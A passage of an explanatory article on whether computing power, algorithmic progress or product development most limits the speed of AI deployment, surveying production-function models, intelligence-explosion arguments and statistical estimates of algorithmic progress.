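# What limits the speed of AI deployment: computing power, algorithms or development time

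## What could limit the speed of AI deployment

AI deployment means putting an artificial intelligence system into use. Developers must first find a method that works, obtain the computers to train a model, test the result and release it. Someone must then keep enough machines running to answer its users, and fit it into the products and routines of other organisations. Researchers disagree about which of these steps most limits the speed of deployment. Some point to the supply of computing power, or compute, some to the discovery of better methods, and others to the slow work of building software and changing how people do their jobs. The answer matters to governments because it affects how long they would have to prepare for a new capability before it was in wide use.

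### From an idea to wide use

The first step is research. Staff at an AI company think of a change to a model's design, training data or training procedure, and they usually try it on a small model first because that takes less compute. Many changes that help a small model do little for a large one. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter essay by Anson Ho for the AI data research group Epoch AI, cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on this point. The essay adds that some ideas, such as training a model to reason step by step, would plausibly have been a waste of time on the much weaker GPT-2. Testing an idea may therefore require a large model, so even research can take a lot of compute.

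Meanwhile the company, or a cloud provider it rents from, has to buy specialised chips, house them in a data centre and connect the site to enough electricity. Amazon built one such site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick. The site has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion.

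Analysts measure the work that chips do in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, the same work would take about two billion years.

Training is how a model learns from data. Developers first collect and clean the data, and software splits text into tokens, units of roughly three quarters of a word. In pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, the model processes an enormous number of examples while software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific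 review with more than 100 contributors. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, reward good answers and run tests, repeating these steps until the model meets their specification. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as only moderately compute-intensive but very labour-intensive. The stages often overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

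Before most people can use a trained model, developers have to combine it with other software to make a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system with a chat window, web access and filters around several models. After release, the developer has to run the model to produce output for users, which is called inference. The developer pays for training once per model, but every request needs inference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes the two phases of inference in detail. In the first, the chips process all the tokens of a user's request in parallel. In the second, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again at each step.

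A shortage of computing power to serve users can limit the deployment of a model that is already on sale. In June 2026, Google limited Meta's use of Gemini models because demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). A month later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) attributes this to surging demand and a shortage of computing power.

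The last step, fitting AI into products and organisations, mostly happens outside the AI companies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives law as an example in a set of lecture slides. A model can pass the bar exam, but his *AI as Normal Technology* points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. A law firm needs a tool that is reliable on its own documents, and its staff have to learn when to trust it. AI developers have begun to help with this work. OpenAI, for instance, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on pesticide recommendations.

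### Three meanings of deployment

People use the word "deployment" for events that can be far apart in time. One is a model's first use inside the company that developed it. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organisation, defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Company staff can use a new model for their own coding and experiments while the public has no access to it.

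How a developer releases a model to the public can also limit the speed of deployment. The two main options are to keep the model on the developer's own servers and sell access, or to publish the weights so that anyone can download and run it as an open-weight model. A developer that sells access can ration or withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot take the model back, and any firm with enough chips can serve it.

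The third meaning is wide use, and its date depends on whether one counts people, firms or hours. According to Narayanan, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Legislators have not settled on one meaning of deployment either. The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act, a bill on the most capable ("frontier") models, counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluation. The Senate's amended text defines deployment as making the model available to a third party. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has a similar definition, but it also requires companies to set out how they assess and reduce risks before they use a frontier model extensively in-house (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A regulator who waited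 for deployment in the statutory sense could still miss the first months of a model's internal use.

### Three candidate limits

The simplest argument that computing power limits deployment is that people want more AI output than the available chips can produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, was growing about 3.4-fold. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would roughly triple every year.

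That demand figure is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from proxies, such as the number of tokens Google processes, that combine small, cheap models with large, expensive ones. Forecasts of a compute shortage also have a mixed record. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once argued that growth in training compute would soon slow because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. But according to Epoch AI's data, the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

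Algorithms could limit the speed of AI deployment because chips are useless without a method for training capable models on them. Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho's best guess is that it falls by a factor of ten each year. At that rate, a company using last year's methods would need ten times the compute to train an equally able model.

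Ho gives a wide range for that guess, from 2 to 50 times a year, and suspects that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Researchers often express such gains as effective compute, which is the compute used in a training run multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become ten times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP. This measure is less meaningful for models trained to imitate a stronger model's output, because their apparent gain in efficiency depends on compute that someone else already used to train the stronger model.

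All of this assumes that we can tell when two models are equally capable. A single benchmark, or standard test, works poorly over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, currently 41. It uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model that places each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale. Comparing the results of models that took several of the same benchmarks shows which benchmarks are harder, and good results on harder benchmarks raise a model's score more.

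Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the scale by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. In mid-September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but newer models have since passed it. Because an ECI value means little on its own, Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark.

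The remaining possible limit is the time it takes to develop and deploy software. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI has benefits and harms when people deploy it, and that habits, organisations and laws change at their own speed however fast the models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path to widespread use into four stages, each with its own speed limits: models, products, early adoption and adaptation. In early adoption, individuals learn to use a tool. Adaptation may require many people to agree on new company structures or laws. They note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The argument is persuasive for wide use across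 an economy, but much less so for first use inside an AI company, where the users built the model and no customer or legislature has to agree.

### Testing for the binding limit

The binding limit on deployment is the step that would bring the final date forward most if it were sped up and the others were left unchanged. Project managers do something similar when they look for the critical path through a construction job. The growth rates above don't identify this step, because methods could improve tenfold a year and still be the main source of delay, or improve slowly and delay nothing.

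Here is an invented example. A company has ordered chips that arrive in month 12. Its researchers will have a new training method ready in month 9. Fitting the resulting model into products takes 6 months more, and that work cannot start until both the chips and the method are there. (To keep the sums short, training itself takes no time.) Deployment then comes in month 18:

deployment month = max(chips, method) + product work = max(12, 9) + 6 = 18

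| Invented case | Chips arrive | Method ready | Product work | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | month 12 | month 9 | 6 months | month 18 |
| Method 3 months sooner | month 12 | month 6 | 6 months | month 18 |
| Chips 3 months sooner | month 9 | month 9 | 6 months | month 15 |
| Product work 3 months faster | month 12 | month 9 | 3 months | month 15 |
| Chips 6 months sooner | month 6 | month 9 | 6 months | month 15 |

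Finishing the method sooner would not speed up deployment, because the company would still have to wait for the chips. Saving three months on either the chips or the product work would bring deployment forward by three months. Getting the chips six months sooner would be no better than getting them three months sooner, because the company would then be waiting for its researchers to finish the method. Relaxing one limit can therefore make another the binding one.

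What limits deployment also depends on whether deployment means use inside the company or release to customers. If the company's engineers can use the bare model as soon as it exists, in month 12, faster product work would not make internal use start any earlier, but it would still bring the product to customers sooner.

Real steps are harder to separate than in this example, mainly because several of them use the same chips. If the researchers need three months of full-scale tests on the new chips before they can trust their method, the method isn't ready until month 15 and deployment slips to month 21. Getting the chips three months earlier would still bring the whole project forward by three months, even though an outsider would see that the chips had arrived and think the researchers were late. What limits deployment also depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips,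 which economists have tried to model.

Government restrictions that slow one step of AI development offer some evidence of how much that step matters, since nobody can rerun the industry with the step sped up. In November 2026, the United States tightened limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced computing resources outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Z.AI's next model, which had been due that month, might not appear until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could grow from six months to twelve or more. These are expected delays to public release, and the actual delays may be shorter.

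Even if these predictions come true, a slowdown is weaker evidence than a speed-up would be, because a large enough delay makes any step the limiting one. In the invented example, the method has three months to spare, so a six-month setback would delay deployment by three months. Long gaps between releases would show that Z.AI and Moonshot cannot easily do without the chips they lost, but not that more chips would have made them faster before the rule.

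## Economic models of researchers and computing power

Extra researchers can make up for missing chips only if they can learn more from fewer or smaller experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Much of the economic work on AI research uses the constant-elasticity (CES) function, which economists also apply to workers and machines in factories:

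Y = (a·L^r + (1 − a)·K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is research labour (human or AI) and K is experiment compute. If L and K both equal 1 today, so does Y. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour at that starting point. There, 1% more labour raises Y by about a%, and 1% more compute raises it by about (1 − a)%. A higher Y gives a laboratory a better model for its own use sooner. The formula leaves out the model's release and wide use.

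The parameter r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can keep speeding up by adding researchers. When it is below 1, they are complements. Extra researchers then help less and less, and Y can never rise above (1 − a)^(1/r). When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, L^a × K^(1 − a). Progress then has no ceiling, but doubling labour less than doubles progress.

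### An example with compute fixed

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the Cobb-Douglas form. The appendix to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the speed of algorithmic progress at roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and 900 times the labour makes it about 42 times as fast.

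With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, r is −1 and the CES formula simplifies to:

Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

Ten times the labour now gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the progress, and 900 times the labour gives about 2.0. Adding labour can never more than double progress, because the compute term keeps the denominator above 0.5.

| Assumed elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
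|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (equal weights) | 4.3 | 240 | none |
| 1 (Greenblatt's exponents) | 3.5 | 42 | none |
| 0.83 (equal weights) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 (equal weights) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The most and least optimistic rows differ by a factor of about 2.4 at ten times the labour and by a factor of 120 at 900 times. A laboratory could therefore measure its gains from a modest increase in labour quite accurately and still have little idea what would happen if AI systems did most of the research. The results also depend on the weights, and the ceiling in the bottom row would be 5 if labour had a weight of 0.8.

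Greenblatt intended the exponents for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so the figure of 42 relies on using them well outside that range. The exponents are also guesses. Redwood Research treats labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 as somewhat plausible, so the gain from ten times the labour could be anywhere from twofold to fivefold. Ten times the labour here means that every employee works ten times as fast, and hiring ten times as many people would help less.

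Faster algorithmic progress speeds up overall AI progress by a smaller factor, because some of the improvement comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. If staff worked four times as fast, algorithmic progress would then be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, guesses that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, which is close to what Greenblatt's exponents imply. Whether AI already makes Anthropic's staff that much more productive is a separate dispute about the company's own records.

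### Estimates from four AI laboratories

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of the elasticity for AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation includes a company's headcount, average wage, research compute and compute price.

Their method relies on the fact that compute has become much cheaper relative to wages. If each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, then:

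ln(compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant for each company

If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a company that doubles its compute per employee has an elasticity of 1. One that quadruples it has an elasticity of 2, and one that changes nothing has an elasticity of 0. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from real data, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data.

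Their alternative version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. The input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs (times a constant, in case smaller tests are informative). This adds training compute to the regression as a control. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

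The two versions reach different conclusions because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Training runs grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive even on cheaper chips, and its price rose faster than wages. Over the same years, compute took a growing share of the companies' research budgets. If researchers need raw compute, this is a sign that the two are substitutes, because the companies shifted spending towards compute as it got cheaper. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, it is a sign of complements, because the companies spent a growing share on those experiments even as they got more expensive, which suggests they could not do without them.

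Adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the raw-compute version were right. This would favour the near-frontier version if the data did not have a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which largely explains its very close fit. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

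An error in the assumed ratio would be harmless if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders cannot check whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split, an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The other data also have problems, because the headcounts include sales and office staff and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

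Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran. That is true of the near-frontier version, whose elasticity is never much above zero, but the raw-compute version is less stable. Its estimate for the years from 2020 is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make labour and compute complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

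### Davidson's case that compute need not stop an acceleration

The elasticity matters most in a scenario called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and find better algorithms. Those algorithms let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that limited compute would soon stop this acceleration. They cited an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that progress could reach at most about six times today's speed if both inputs are weighted equally.

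Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), labelled a rough research note. Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while automated research could multiply labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Davidson suggests fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

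These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, though only some of them imply that the true value is higher. An estimate from a narrow range of data could be too high or too low. The argument about cleverer workers is stronger because researchers can use judgement to save compute, by designing better experiments or stopping unpromising ones early. They can also run the same test at a smaller scale, which has no real equivalent in the washing machine factory Davidson uses as a comparison.

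Davidson also estimates r from the maximum speed-up it implies. Economists' estimates of r run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given how much unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips. Davidson therefore thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This argument depends on intuition about a situation nobody has observed, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

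Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. During a software explosion, it could therefore run more and more experiments without adding chips.

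One objection is that useful experiments get larger as frontier models do, because small tests can mislead. If a useful test takes 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only 100 at a time, however good its algorithms are. Davidson answers that researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

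The historical argument is weaker than it looks. A company's experiments depend on its own stock of chips, which may have grown as fast as its training runs even if the world's supply did not. Companies also hired many more researchers over the same decade, which could have masked some of the effect of having fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments did become scarcer at the leading laboratories, steady progress would be hard to reconcile with an elasticity of substitution near zero, but it could still be consistent with one of 0.7.

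Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block the early stages of a software explosion but could well block later ones. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He also says that whether r is −0.2 or 0 makes little difference until labour has grown enormously. But with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast in the first case and about 32 times as fast in the second. A year's work would then take about five weeks or under two weeks, which is a considerable difference for anyone trying to prepare for the result.

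A Forethought study estimates that full automation of AI research would at first speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The range is based partly on surveys of researchers and partly on a Cobb-Douglas model.

### Ideas that get harder to find

A one-off jump in speed is different from an acceleration that keeps going. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so the same effort tends to yield smaller gains later. Economists describe this with an equation from work by Charles Jones in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes it as:

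growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is the efficiency of the technology, E is research effort and θ is a scaling constant. In AI research, E is the combination of labour and compute that the production function calculates. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find: with a positive β, every improvement in A makes the next percentage gain harder. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. (The worked example above in effect set λ to 1.)

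Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that labour is the only input. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so E doubles. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up with every improvement if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record the number of tests they run and the gain from each update. The estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If λ is 1, growth would slow by about 13% each time efficiency doubled. Epoch AI cites a ratio of 0.32 for the whole American economy. On the same assumption, growth would then slow by more than three quarters with each doubling. Epoch AI's median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but each was based on a single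 average growth rate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the equation to recent AI systems and splits the feedback into two parts. AI must take over research tasks quickly enough, or the remaining human work limits the pace of research. The amount of research each chip can do must also grow quickly enough, or the company spreads a fixed workforce of AI researchers over more and more tasks. Each part has its own ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1 for a lasting acceleration.

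Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio for the takeover of tasks is 3.45, well above 1. The ratio for research per chip is only 1.07, because the efficiency of running models has improved only slightly faster (about 2.5-fold a year) than laboratory staff has grown (about 2.4-fold). Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for those inputs. The model leaves out experiment compute.

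*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill wrote with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, takes the opposite extreme and treats experiment compute as the only research input. In that model, adding researchers would not speed up algorithmic progress, and slower growth in experiment compute would eventually slow it.

Combining the idea equation with the production function shows how much the conditions for an explosion depend on experiments. With an elasticity above 1, an explosion needs λ/β above 1, as before. With an elasticity of exactly 1, better algorithms increase only labour's contribution to research effort, so the required ratio rises to about 1.8 under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Most of the central estimates that Tadepalli collects are below that, although one for language models is slightly above it, at 1.89. The comparison is rough because the studies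 measure research effort in different ways. With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find (a negative β), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Those results hold only if better algorithms leave the supply of useful experiments unchanged. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for each experiment as quickly as they cut the computing power needed for each AI researcher, both inputs grow at the same rate. The required ratio then returns to 1, and the elasticity no longer affects whether an explosion happens. So the disagreement over near-frontier experiments may matter more than the exact elasticity.

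Cunningham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop at once. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Converting it from labour into research progress with Greenblatt's exponent would give only about 5% a point. But these are averages over a period when the effect was rising, so the latest point may have added more than the average.

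All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, which is reasonable over a few months but not over several years. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) allow for progress in other kinds of research and for extra economic output that pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

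### Dividing research among many workers

Even with plenty of chips and easy ideas, some research steps have to happen one after another. The idea equation accounts for duplicated effort through λ, but it still implies that a company can reach any speed by adding enough researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers worked on it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

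Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", which covers the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the amount these tools can put to use at once. Trammell thinks the supply of researchers was usually the limit in the past. Automation could make the tools the limit instead, by increasing the number of AI researchers much faster than the tools improve.

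If the tools improve at least as quickly as research effort grows, the usual results hold. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising indefinitely.

One obstacle is that many computations have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a company needs ten experiments of three days each, and the design of each depends on the previous result, so the series takes 30 days. With ten times as many chips, the company could run ten such series at once, but each would still take 30 days unless the chips were faster.

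Coordination is the other obstacle. A million AI researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their improvements. This may be easier for them than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share records directly. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain from this. Identical copies also tend to share blind spots, at least until developers learn to make them more varied. Greenblatt's exponents do not account for these losses because they apply to making workers faster, not to adding more workers.

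Trammell does not estimate how severe the limits are, so we cannot yet use the argument to predict how long a delay to expect. The report proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents stopped helping would be a first measurement of the limit, at least for small models.

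*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar point about the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose the first round takes six months and every later one is 10% shorter. Infinitely many rounds would then fit into five years. But if no round can take less than a month, the rounds stop getting shorter after about four years and continue at twelve a year. Growth would still be much faster than at the start, but it would no longer accelerate. The length of a large training run could set such a minimum.

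## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress

All of these economic models need a figure for how fast algorithms improve. Researchers can't observe this rate directly, so they infer it from existing AI models. They collect each model's training compute, release date and performance, and estimate how performance rises with compute. When newer models perform better than their compute would predict, researchers attribute the difference to algorithmic progress and express it as the amount of compute saved.

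Companies have usually improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time, so statisticians have to decide how much of each gain to attribute to better methods and how much to more chips. The data come almost entirely from models that developers have released or described in papers, so the estimates are of little help in working out when a company first used a method internally or how quickly people adopted the result.

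### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered 231 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, that had been tested on standard benchmarks for predicting the next piece of a text. A model's score is its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow.

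Ho and colleagues began with a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens in its training data (D). They then let each parameter and each token count for more as time passed:

loss = A / (N·e^(g·t))^α + B / (D·e^(h·t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and A, B, α and β are constants. The rates g and h are the yearly gains in how efficiently models use parameters and data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed to reach a given loss falls at a yearly rate of g + h and halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years.

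In the study's preferred version of the formula, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The study tested around 90 versions. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. These estimates cover only pre-training.

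Growth in compute contributed more than algorithms did over the same years. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, while better algorithms, if the trend held, improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, since no models in their data showed a gain even half that size. In a separate comparison of older and newer models, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%. The largest single advance Ho and colleagues measured was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It reduced the compute needed for the same performance about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

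Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a more basic problem. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at a given date. In practice their methods differ, and this affects how much compute they choose to use. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula attributes some of the gains from those methods to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with poor methods use extra compute to make up for them, the formula overestimates it. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

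### Estimates from benchmarks

The tests that Ho and colleagues used measure how well a model predicts the next word, which is some way from doing useful work, and they miss most of what post-training adds. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker therefore measure ability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given time horizon falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year. But they had only two model families, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, for estimating how time horizon depends on compute.

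*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later paper by Ho and co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses the combined scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relates a model's ability to its training compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is the gain in ability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared models within a single family, such as the four sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Models in a family share their methods and data, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. The researchers then calculated b for every model and measured how fast it rose.

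Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 a year. But the result depends heavily on which family sets the slope:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute, most capable models | Yearly fall in compute, most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
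| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

A small change in k has a large effect on the estimate because k is the divisor in an exponent. A low k also attributes more of the improvement to b, which raises the estimate further. Ho and co-authors are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but had no strong reason to drop them. Each family has only four models, and the ranges in the table don't include the uncertainty in k.

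They also tried other methods on much the same data. Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7 to 3.5 times a year, which is probably too low because, with this method, better algorithms make compute look more useful than it is. An ordinary regression of ability on compute and date gave 20 times a year. The choice of method alone can therefore move the estimate from about 3 to about 20 times a year.

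### Estimates from prices

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used for training, but they publish prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, so longer reasoning raised the cost. For a given score on graduate-level science questions or competition mathematics, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They had too little data on software engineering to conclude much about it.

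Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this fall. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any firm can host these, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of running them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining fall was about threefold a year. Tadepalli gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

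This estimate only partly supports the similar one for 2012–2023, because it concerns inference. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by making it smaller and training it for longer. According to work that Tadepalli cites, cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Prices could therefore fall quickly even if the cost of training a model to the same level stayed the same.

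### Scher's catch-up estimate

The highest estimates are of catch-up progress, a narrower measure of how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a level of ability falls once some model has reached it. Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of a dozen levels, Scher kept only the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them.

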